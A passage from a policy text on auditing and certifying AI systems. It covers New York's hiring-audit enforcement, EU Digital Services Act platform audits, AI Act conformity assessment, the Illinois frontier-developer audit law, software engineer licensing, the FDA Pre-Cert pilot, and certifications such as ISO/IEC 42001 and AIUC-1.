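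In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's account of the review, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), gives the main figures. The department had found one problem in the audits published by 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

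The second look at the 32 audits is the most useful part of the review because it checked the regulator's work, as the repeat measurements in Gujarat checked the work of pollution auditors. The 17 problems were potential violations, and a court might reject some. If all 17 were real, the department had missed 16. The Comptroller found that the department's staff had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their tools.

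Demonstrations would help with the employers the department already knows about. To find the rest, the city could require every large employer to state each year whether it uses software to rank or score applicants, and to give the ground for any exemption it claims. A false statement would then be a violation in itself, and the department could much more easily tell why an employer had no audit.

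### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Companies cannot exempt themselves from the Digital Services Act because the European Commission names those it covers, including Facebook, TikTok, Amazon and Google Search. The Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Each year, every company covered must assess the "systemic risks" its service creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take steps to reduce them. It also has more definite duties, such as telling people who report a post what it decided.

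Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) notes that Article 37 requires each company to hire an auditor every year "at its own expense". The auditor must not have sold the company services related to the audit in the previous year, and its fee must not depend on the result. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. With either of the last two, the auditor must recommend improvements, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching a duty, but does not have to act on the auditor's opinion.

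Three large accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares those audits with the second round, which covered 23 services. Positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79%, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%.

Part of this is probably the steady improvement KPMG calls it. But KPMG sells these audits, and the percentages leave out every duty on which an auditor reached no conclusion, which for some services in the second round was as many as a fifth. The mix of services had also changed, because four had their first audit that year.

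The overall verdicts are much harsher. About five in six services received a negative overall opinion in each round, largely because failing one duty is usually enough. Users learn little from a verdict that nearly every service receives, whether it is a pass or a fail. In the second round the only service with a fully positive report was Stripchat, a pornographic site, while Wikipedia went from having no negative opinions to having the highest share of any service. Part of that change arose because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion for every duty in the article.

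Auditors were most willing to fail companies on precise duties. In 43% of the second-round audit reports, they gave a negative opinion on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to a report they made and how they can contest the decision. An auditor can check promptness by sampling these reports and counting the late replies. On the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, auditors instead gave many positive opinions with comments, which KPMG attributes partly to how broadly the law describes those duties.

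According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), most of the first auditors handled those broad duties by checking that a company had a documented process for assessing risk and that its paperwork was consistent. For example, a company must assess a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact" on its risks. At least three auditors recommended a clearer internal policy on when to do this, but none of the three said that a particular feature should have been assessed and wasn't, since that would have required deciding what counts as critical.

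Other researchers have also found the first reports weak. Zornetta (2026) studied all 19 and found significant problems with how auditors verified what platforms disclose about themselves. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined how auditors checked duties that concern algorithms, including the ban on using children's personal profiles to target advertisements. An auditor can test compliance with that ban directly by creating accounts for invented teenagers, giving each different interests and recording which advertisements they see. If the advertisements match the interests, the company may be breaking the ban, even if its written policies forbid such targeting.

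### X replaces its auditor

X, formerly Twitter, chose the consultancy FTI for its first audit. FTI was the only auditor in that round to give a negative opinion on a company's handling of systemic risks. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation and advertising affected those risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but never produced it. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving some borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk, although leaving the posts up could also create risk.

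X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission was already investigating it and might reach a different view. It hired another firm, BDO, for the second audit. BDO follows an accountancy industry group's guidance that auditors should often give no opinion on a duty the Commission is investigating. Because of the same guidance, auditors in the first round gave no opinion on the systemic risks of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

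The auditors withhold an opinion because the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. As Albert points out, they may also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. But an auditor can give an opinion on the evidence it has and say what it did not see, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report from documents alone. Without the auditors' opinion, the public loses a second assessment of the companies that the regulator suspects most.

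According to KPMG's analysis, BDO gave X no negative opinions on individual duties, but its overall opinion was negative because of the number of open investigations. On 5 December 2025, shortly after the report appeared, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. BDO had given no opinion on X's compliance with those rules because they had been under investigation since 2023. Someone who counted only the opinions BDO gave would therefore have thought X was one of the more compliant platforms.

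Albert suspects that X wanted an auditor it could expect to withhold judgement. The timing supports that, although X may have had other reasons. Companies do not always drop a harsh auditor. FTI has given Pornhub a negative opinion on protecting children two years running, and Pornhub kept the firm. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors by the second.

A regulator can discourage such a change without forbidding it. When an American listed company replaces its financial auditor, it must disclose any serious disagreement with the old one within four business days, and ask that auditor to state publicly whether the company's account is accurate. Under a similar rule, X would have had to describe its dispute with FTI when it hired BDO.

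### What regulators have done with the results

The Commission can find failures without waiting for an auditor. In May 2026 it fined the marketplace Temu €200 million, mainly over a 2024 risk assessment (Loyens & Loeff, *The Commission takes the lead*). Temu had not published an audit report by December 2025. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods.

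More definite criteria seem to have helped in the third round, whose reports began to appear in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their own procedures with the guidelines on protecting children that the Commission published in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would drive users to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument, but an auditor can do little alone, because only the regulator can make Pornhub change.

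The European Commission began a general evaluation of the Digital Services Act on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish by November 2027. Its announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, lists several provisions the evaluation will cover, including complaint handling and codes of conduct, but doesn't mention audits. The call for evidence is open until 22 January 2027, so critics can still raise the question of withheld audit opinions.

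### Assessing one's own system under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adapts a method that Europe already uses for toys, lifts and medical devices. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its maker must show that the system meets legal requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 43 determines who checks whether the system meets these requirements.

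The Act's third annex lists one group of high-risk uses, divided into eight areas. Providers assess themselves in seven of these: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The provider of a hiring program, for example, checks its own quality management, examines its technical documents against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring match those documents. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark familiar from electrical goods, and registers the system in an EU database.

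The eighth area is biometrics, which includes facial recognition. Here the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied official European standards or specifications. If these don't exist, or the provider has followed only some of them, it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to do such assessments. A notified body examines the provider's documents and data and can demand further tests. If no other check is enough, it can ask for access to the model itself.

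The other group covers AI in products that already need outside assessment under EU safety law. Diagnostic software usually needs this assessment because it is a medical device, and the AI Act as adopted in 2024 added its own requirements to the procedure. A hospital would normally have an outside assessment of a program that reads X-rays, but only the seller's own assessment of a program that shortlists nurses. The CE mark looks much the same on both, but a buyer can check for the four-digit number that follows it when a notified body (an outside assessor) has taken part.

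Providers can also argue that a listed use is not high-risk, for instance because the program only does preparatory work for a human decision. They must document their reasons and show them to a regulator on request. The Act does not allow this argument for systems that profile people, which rules it out for most programs that score applicants. New York's rule is less strict, because an employer can avoid it by changing how much weight it gives the score.

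The EU chose self-assessment partly because few outside assessors had relevant experience. The Act's preamble says that outside assessment should stay limited at first, and the Commission can extend it to the other seven areas later. The value of a self-assessment to outsiders depends on how likely a regulator is to ask for the documents and find a fault. The maximum fine for a provider that breaks its duties is the same as for general-purpose models.

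An outside auditor can also miss serious problems. The German company TÜV Rheinland had approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants that was secretly filling many of them with industrial silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's Court of Justice later held that a certifier of this kind, called a notified body, had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the products unless it had evidence that something was wrong. EU law on medical devices now requires unannounced visits at least once every five years.

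The AI Act's conformity assessments have no track record yet. The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, the National Law Review reported. The official standards were late, and without them providers would have had to interpret broad requirements on their own.

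### Illinois and frontier developers

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. California and New York already made these companies publish safety information, but neither requires an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's bill had required audits, but negotiators removed the requirement after heavy lobbying (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from making companies document their safety work to making them show that it operates as intended.

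The Illinois law SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

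From 1 January 2028, each company must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages risks from using models internally. Each year an outside auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with these requirements, explains any important deviation and assesses the company's internal controls.

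Some provisions on access and reporting are strong. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The report must describe the method, the kinds of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. It must also name everyone who took part, and the lead auditor must sign it, which puts that person's own reputation at stake.

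The criteria are weaker, because the company writes most of them and an auditor can rarely show that it broke a vague promise. The law makes this worse by fining companies that don't follow their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. But a company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see the change.

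The auditor's independence depends mainly on two rules: neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The law doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a firm that sells advice to a developer could also audit it. The developer still chooses its auditor and can replace it every year. Illinois has no equivalent of Gujarat's repeat measurements, and the Act sets no penalty for an auditor who files a false report.

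Illinois officials may see no more of the report than the public does. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. Officials who ask for access also get a redacted version, whereas the Digital Services Act gives the regulator the full text. The Illinois law exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from public records requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one, perhaps in a lawsuit. It would be simpler to have companies send officials an unredacted copy every year.

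An audit report can lead to a penalty if it shows that the company broke its framework. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The smallest companies the law covers have $500 million in annual revenue, of which $1 million is 0.2%. For the largest developers, the fine matters far less than the publicity. The law does not require a company to carry out the auditor's recommendations or even to respond to them, which the EU requires of platforms.

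### Federal law

No federal law requires audits of frontier developers. Illinois has prepared for one, and could let companies comply with a federal rule instead of the state's if it required equivalent audits and incident reports. Federal policy could also end the Illinois audits before they start. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

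Members of Congress have proposed both voluntary and compulsory checks. A 2024 bill from Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, the VET AI Act, would have had NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside assessors. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test advanced models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that released a model without taking part. Government testing would prevent developers from choosing their own examiners, but it would need a large technical staff. The accord of September 2026 relies instead on auditors whom the companies hire voluntarily.

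### Can a law create a profession?

The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but nobody has agreed on any for judging whether a frontier developer manages catastrophic risk well. Few organisations have the skills to make that judgement. Critics can fairly object that Illinois requires a profession that doesn't yet exist. If companies have to hire auditors by 2028, they may choose a large accountancy firm that can check paperwork but knows little about AI.

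Supporters can reply that people won't train as auditors until there are customers, and that a legal deadline creates those customers. The record so far supports this, at least in numbers. Researchers found 19 bias audits within a month of New York's law taking effect, and all 19 platforms in Europe's first round got an auditor. Illinois also gives companies almost 18 months to prepare, and the six that signed the White House accord must hire auditors a year before the state's requirement takes effect.

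But the same laws also show that requiring audits does not ensure they are thorough or reliable. New York's law required a table of ratios, and that is what auditors supplied. In Europe, auditors had to determine whether platforms had assessed their risks, and they mostly checked that the assessments existed. In Gujarat, a legal duty had supported an industry of auditors for years, but their reports were still unreliable.

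American financial auditing is an encouraging precedent, though a slow one. In the 1930s, Congress required audited accounts from companies that sold securities to the public. Accountants already had professional bodies and state licences by then, which AI auditors lack. Even so, in 1938 the drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out to have listed about $19 million of inventory and customer debts that did not exist. Its auditors had not inspected the inventory, because normal practice did not require it. The profession changed its rules the next year, and auditors began to attend inventory counts and check debts with customers.

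The objection is therefore a good reason to expect poor audits at first, but less reason to delay requiring them. Without paying clients, auditors would have little chance to learn which methods work. Companies and courts may treat the early reports as proof of safety, as one court treated compliance with the standard for DNA software. A state can reduce that danger by checking auditors from the first year and publishing the mistakes it finds.

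California's legislators have tried to regulate the auditors themselves. AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct. A register would let clients see which auditors have a record of complaints, but it would not test auditors' competence. SB 813, from the same year, originally went further: the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would give developers as strong a reason to look for the most lenient certifier as to seek certification at all, so the scheme would depend on the attorney general's willingness to withdraw approval from lenient certifiers.

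Illinois could begin by having a second team redo part of each audit, chosen at random after the first auditor has signed the report. The state's emergency management agency can already charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, and a small amendment could allow the same fees to pay for the second team.

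## Certifying developers and their companies

A company selling a diagnostic program might tell a hospital that its engineers hold professional certificates, that the company is certified to an international standard, and that the program has passed an outside assessment. All three claims could be true even if the program misses a fifth of tumours. The hospital needs to know which of these checks, if any, involved measuring how many tumours the program misses.

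| Holder of the certificate | What the certificate can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The holder once passed an exam or had certain training | Whether the holder worked on this program, or could have delayed its release |
| A company | The company has procedures for managing AI and was following them when the assessor looked | How well a particular program works |
| A product | One version met the criteria under the test conditions | How a later version performs, or the same version in a different hospital |

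A certificate may be voluntary, but a licence is a legal requirement, so a surgeon who loses one has to stop operating, while a programmer who loses a certificate can usually carry on working. Licensing also prevents the self-selection that Edelman found among websites with TRUSTe's seal, because people who would fail the assessment cannot skip it and still work legally. But licensing excludes competent people who lack the right paperwork, and if the standard is low, it gives everyone in the occupation the equivalent of a pass from a lax auditor.

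### The software engineer's licence

American states license the engineers who take responsibility for structures such as bridges. In June 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers too. *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* reports that the state's engineering board expected this to improve both the education of software developers and their work, but expresses doubt that it would. The board also had to solve a legal problem, because Texas restricted the use of the word "engineer" and thousands of people already had "software engineer" as their job title.

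The main argument for licensing software engineers was safety. Parnas (2002), in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, pointed out that software had replaced mechanical and electrical parts in medical devices, factories and aircraft, so the public depended on it much as they depended on other engineering. The standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing several. One programmer had written most of its software, and no law required the programmer to have any qualification.

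The ACM, the computing society whose code of ethics McNamara and colleagues tested, opposed licensing. Its council decided against supporting licensing in May 1999, and later withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too close to the licensing effort. The council objected that the existing licence for professional engineers did not suit software. The ACM also argued that a licence would give the public a false sense of security. According to a summary of the argument in a student project at Stanford University (2010), software projects differ so much that no exam could cover what all of them require. A pass would therefore guarantee little, and an exam strict enough to be informative might exclude 90% of the people then doing the work. An ACM task force that considered safety-critical software separately, in *Should Software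 Engineers Be Licensed?*, also advised against licensing.

These objections are stronger against a single exam for everyone than against licensing itself. Medicine is also too varied for one exam, so doctors take further exams in their specialties. A state could have licensed only the people who write software for radiation machines and tested them on that work.

Few people took up the licence. By May 2002 Texas had 44 licensed engineers who specialised in software. Opponents had feared that companies would leave the state to avoid the rule, but there was no sign by then that any had. Ten state boards later supported a national exam, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. NCEES, the council that sets American engineering exams, first offered it in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five years, and 19 registered for the April 2018 sitting.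 NCEES dropped the exam after April 2019.

As IEEE-USA InSight noted, candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam, and many competent software engineers had the wrong background for it. Few of them needed the licence anyway, which was probably a more basic problem. Most states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so a programmer at a medical device company could do the same job without it. The exam's failure is therefore poor evidence about whether a compulsory licence would have made software safer, but it does suggest that a voluntary qualification will not last if employers don't ask for it.

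### Oaths, and who makes the decisions

Mittelstadt suggests licensing people who work on high-risk AI, which would avoid that problem because the licence would be compulsory. Others have proposed an oath. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni drafted one for AI developers in 2018, based on the Hippocratic Oath, and the mathematician Hannah Fry called for something similar the next year.

Promises can change behaviour. In a 2024 study, Janis Zickfeld and colleagues asked 21,506 British and American participants to play a game in which they could make money by evading a tax, and tested whether promising to be honest beforehand made a difference. Ten of the 21 oaths tested raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. But those participants kept or broke their promise within minutes and on their own. A developer's oath would have to last for years, under pressure from managers and deadlines.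 Outsiders would also learn no more from it than from a signature on a vague code. The Netherlands dealt with this by backing its bankers' oath with penalties. Since 2015 the law has required bank employees to take the oath, and a disciplinary body can fine those who break the associated rules or bar them from banking for up to three years.

The main objection to licences and oaths is that teams and companies make the important decisions. A more skilful programmer might have avoided the Therac-25's software errors, but the manufacturer had removed the hardware safeguards of earlier models, and after the first accidents it told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. In a company that makes diagnostic software, one team may choose the training data, another train the model, and an executive set the launch date. A program can fail because of how those choices combine, even if an examiner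 would not fault any of the people involved.

But teams also design buildings, and the law often requires one licensed engineer to sign the structural drawings. A builder who wants to cut corners then has to find an engineer willing to risk their career. A regulator could require a named, licensed person to approve each release of a diagnostic program. That person would need to see all the test results and have protection against dismissal for refusing. The regulator would also have to revoke some licences, or companies would look for whoever was most willing to sign.

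### The FDA vets nine companies

If companies make the decisions, it may make more sense to certify them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, tried this from 2017 to 2022. American device law dates from 1976 and suits equipment that changes slowly, but a developer may want to update its software every few weeks. Through precertification, or Pre-Cert, the FDA aimed to vet the developer thoroughly so that each of its products would need less review.

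According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, the FDA was meant to appraise a company, then decide whether a given product needed review before sale. Any review would be shorter than usual. The company would then monitor how the product performed in use, and could lose the FDA's confidence if the results were poor.

Nine organisations took part in the pilot: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains that there were only nine because a federal paperwork law requires an agency to get approval before asking ten or more organisations the same questions.

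The FDA looked for excellence in patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and what it called a proactive culture. Its staff visited companies or met them remotely, and talked to people in engineering, security, clinical affairs, customer service and human resources. They used these appraisals, a public workshop and published research to collect 250 indicators and metrics in nine categories. These included complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (withdrawing an update and restoring the previous version). Such figures need interpretation, because a company with many rollbacks may be releasing careless updates or may be unusually quick to notice and reverse its mistakes.

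The FDA also saw differences in how companies used their figures. Some could show that they had followed their written procedures. More mature companies could explain which indicators they monitored to keep a product safe, and the most mature could name an occasion when they had improved a product or procedure because of an indicator. Any assessor could ask for such an example, because inventing a convincing one, with dated records, is harder than writing a policy. The FDA found that evidence of how well procedures worked was more informative than the procedures alone.

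FDA staff tested whether an appraisal could replace part of an ordinary review by going back to applications they had already decided and swapping some of the usual software documents for information about the company. Reviewers could work with either a bare statement that the company was precertified or a detailed report. A summary of intermediate length worked worst because it raised more questions than it answered. The FDA then planned to put new products through both an ordinary review and a mock precertified one and compare the results.

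This second test ran into legal trouble. The FDA could use it only for products on its "De Novo" route, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and the nine volunteer companies had few of those. An approval on this route also sets rules for similar devices that other manufacturers make later, so the FDA could not limit the experiment to its volunteers. The agency could not make the volunteers provide extra information either. They provided a good deal anyway, but in forms that were hard to compare. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and said it would need new powers from Congress. At least one expert had warned it of this early on and felt vindicated, according to *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022).

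The first appraisals also produced results too vague to support regulatory decisions. The FDA had not fixed its criteria beforehand, because it wanted to learn what to look for. It concluded that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and it could not yet say for which low-risk devices an appraisal would be enough. Congress could remove the legal obstacles, but appraising a company would still not show how many tumours its program misses.

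### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate examines

Companies can already pay for a certification that resembles the FDA's appraisal in some ways. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, requires a company to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its systems, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. The company must also justify leaving out any of the 38 controls listed in an annex. A certifier reads the company's documents, then interviews staff and checks samples of records.

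Suppose the maker of a diagnostic program has promised to test every version before release. The certifier might discover that the company has no test results for the version it released in March, a serious finding that a hospital could not have made by trying the program out. But the certifier does not repeat the tests, and the standard sets no limit on missed tumours. A company that accepted a 20% miss rate, recorded its reasons and monitored the rate carefully might still get its certificate.

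The company also chooses which parts of its business to have certified, so a buyer should check that the certificate covers the team that makes the product. If it does, the certificate is some evidence that the company will handle future problems well. For example, a company that keeps no record of which version each hospital has cannot warn the affected hospitals about a fault.

### Licences for frontier developers

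Some people have proposed making company approval compulsory for frontier developers. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the development of AI above a certain level of capability, and be able to take the licence away. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley included a licensing body in a legislative framework that September. Support for the idea later faded, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

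No American law requires frontier developers to have a licence. In Illinois, a developer that breaks its safety framework will face a fine but can keep operating. The EU makes companies notify the Commission of their most powerful models, and the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn, but companies don't need its permission before releasing one. China comes closer to licensing, because many public chatbots there need a security assessment and registration before launch, though much of the assessment concerns political content.

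The argument for a licence is strongest where a single failure could be catastrophic, because a fine would come too late to prevent the harm. Governments license nuclear reactors for this reason. A regulator could also require licensed developers to give auditors full access, so that auditors would no longer depend on an invitation. But a regulator of frontier developers would start without agreed auditing standards or the decades of data on failures that nuclear regulators have. A demanding licence could also protect large companies from smaller competitors, which is a reason to be careful when large companies ask for one.

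Taking a licence away would be difficult too. A regulator would hesitate to shut down a developer whose models run in thousands of hospitals and banks, and it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. A workable scheme would need milder penalties, such as letting the company continue its existing services but forbidding it to train a larger model.

### Certifying the product

A certificate for a product avoids some of these problems because the assessor examines what the customer will use. IEEE, a large association of engineers that also writes technical standards, began work on one in October 2018. *How certification can promote responsible innovation in the algorithmic age* (2020), an article by Meeri Haataja in The Next Web, lists the original criteria as accountability (including how people oversee the system), transparency, and the reduction of algorithmic bias. IEEE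 later named the programme CertifAIEd and added privacy to the criteria. An assessor decides which criteria matter for a given system and checks the company's evidence against them.

These criteria are mostly ethical, so a hospital would still need separate evidence of accuracy. Under the bias criteria, the assessor judges whether a system's bias is acceptable, and a buyer should find out what figure the assessor accepted and why. Haataja expected certification to put market pressure on companies that neglect these matters. This works only if bad systems fail certification and customers avoid uncertified systems, and TRUSTe's seal shows that neither is guaranteed.

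The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), the insurer that donated to AVERI, launched a certificate for AI agents called AIUC-1 in 2025. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. If a shop uses an agent to handle refunds, for example, the auditor would look for settings that restrict which payment tools the agent can use, a limit on the size of refunds, and a log of everything the agent did. A tester would then try to make the agent pay a refund it should refuse. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, between yearly audits.

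Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). AIUC's staff look for gaps in the company's controls, help close them, and then test the agent. An outside auditor examines the evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm AIUC approved to do these audits.

AIUC's help with repairs probably makes some agents safer, but it also means that AIUC tests controls it helped to design. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC also writes the standard, approves the auditors and sells insurance for certified agents, while the company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor and which agent to submit. He compares this to the credit-rating agencies that inflated the ratings of companies that paid them before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they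 would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This gives AIUC an incentive to be strict, but only about losses it would have to pay for.

The number of tests can also sound more reassuring than it is. KPMG (2026) announced in August that its product aIQ Capture had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. If a product passed 900 tests that resembled a random sample of its work, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.33%, or 33 failures in 10,000 tasks. (With no failures in *n* tests, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*.) Tests designed to provoke failures are harder than ordinary work, so the usual rate may be lower, but an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit it repeatedly.

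### Pairing AIUC-1 with SOC 2

In October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 report. Software companies commonly use SOC 2 reports to show customers how they protect data. An accountant examines the company's controls over security and, if the company wants, over matters such as privacy and the availability of the service. The two organisations call their offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

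Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense because SOC 2 covers the company's general controls while AIUC-1 tests a particular agent. It also brings in accountants who can lose the right to practise, since only licensed accountants may issue SOC 2 reports. Desai, who runs Schellman, welcomes the combination but says better methods do not make an assessor independent.

With SOC 2, too, the client chooses the auditor, and Zeltser writes that firms promising "fast and easy" reports have damaged its credibility. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* that the AICPA is taking comments on a revision of the criteria until 15 January 2027, so buyers comparing two reports next year should check that the auditors used the same version.

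### From a good developer to a good system

Many buyers will see only the company's certificate and will have to infer from it that the product is good. Similarly, the FDA's pilot was based on the assumption that a company that consistently applies rigorous procedures will make safe and effective software. A hospital can rely on this assumption only if several premises hold.

The assessor must be able to tell good developers from bad ones. The FDA's early appraisals were too vague for that, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier sees mainly the company's own records.

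Certifying developers also works only if good developers usually make good systems. This is plausible, since a company that tracks its defects should fix more of them, but the pilot covered too few products to test it. A company with a long record of safe products can still make a dangerous one, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the aircraft, which had software that could push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

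A developer's good procedures are a reason to trust a particular system only if that system went through them. It may not have, because the developer bought the program from another company or skipped a step to meet a deadline. The French manufacturer PIP, for example, had an approved quality system while it was filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

The system must also suit the buyer. A program tested carefully on adults may fail in a children's hospital. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 response to an international body of financial regulators, AIUC says that a provider's certificates do not by themselves show that a customer has set up a system properly. The point is correct, though AIUC has a commercial interest in making it because it sells a certificate for individual systems.

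Finally, the hospital must assume that nothing important has changed since the assessment. If it is 90% confident of each of these five premises, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is only 59% (0.9⁵). The program might work even if one of them fails, so 59% is not the chance that it works. But the hospital should not treat the company's certificate as proof that the program works.

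The inference may be enough for a program that sends appointment reminders, where a mistake does little harm. For a diagnostic program, the hospital can use the certificate as the FDA hoped to use its appraisals, to spend less time on the developer's general procedures and more on testing the program with the hospital's own X-rays.

### When a certificate should end

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Each yearly audit typically takes 30% to 40% as long as the main on-site audit, according to startiso's training course *Module 5*. If a fault appears at a random moment and the next check is certain to find it, the fault remains for six months on average with yearly checks and six weeks with quarterly ones. More frequent checks are worth paying for when a product changes often or a fault could do serious harm.

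A certificate needs triggers for reassessment as well as an expiry date, because a developer may replace the model behind a product the day after the assessment. AIUC lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, including a different model, new instructions or tools, wider permissions, weaker human oversight, a new group of customers and a serious incident. The assessor can limit the new tests to what has changed if the company can show that the rest is unaffected. If the shop raises its agent's refund limit from £50 to £5,000, for example, the assessor should test the refund controls again but may not need to repeat the tests on data leaks. Until the refund controls have been retested, the certificate should cover only refunds of up to £50.

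Certificates for companies need similar rules. Google completed its purchase of Fitbit in January 2021, while the FDA's pilot was still running, and Pear Therapeutics filed for bankruptcy in 2023. A new owner may keep the old procedures or dismiss the people who ran them, and a bankrupt company may stop monitoring its products. A certifier should therefore reassess a company soon after a takeover, a large round of redundancies or the departure of its safety team. A person's certificate should depend on their own conduct. Otherwise, an engineer who objected to a bad release could be decertified along with the manager who ordered it.

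A certifier should suspend a certificate if the holder misses a retest or refuses to hand over records, or if a serious incident casts doubt on the original verdict. It should withdraw the certificate if the holder deceived the assessor or fails to fix a serious fault by an agreed date. The certifier also needs deadlines for its own decisions, so that bad companies do not keep their certificates for months, as some of TRUSTe's members did.

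Customers have to hear about these decisions. A public register should show which version and use each certificate covers, the date of the last test, and any suspension or withdrawal with the reason. The register helps new buyers, but a hospital that has already bought a program is unlikely to check it again, so the certifier should require the company to notify existing customers of any suspension or withdrawal within a few days. The hospital can also insist on a contract that lets it stop using the program without penalty if the certificate is withdrawn.

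## Setting up an ethics board

A company can set up an ethics board if it expects many questions that audits and certificates can't settle. For example, the maker of a diagnostic program may have to decide whether to sell it to an insurer that would use it to set premiums.

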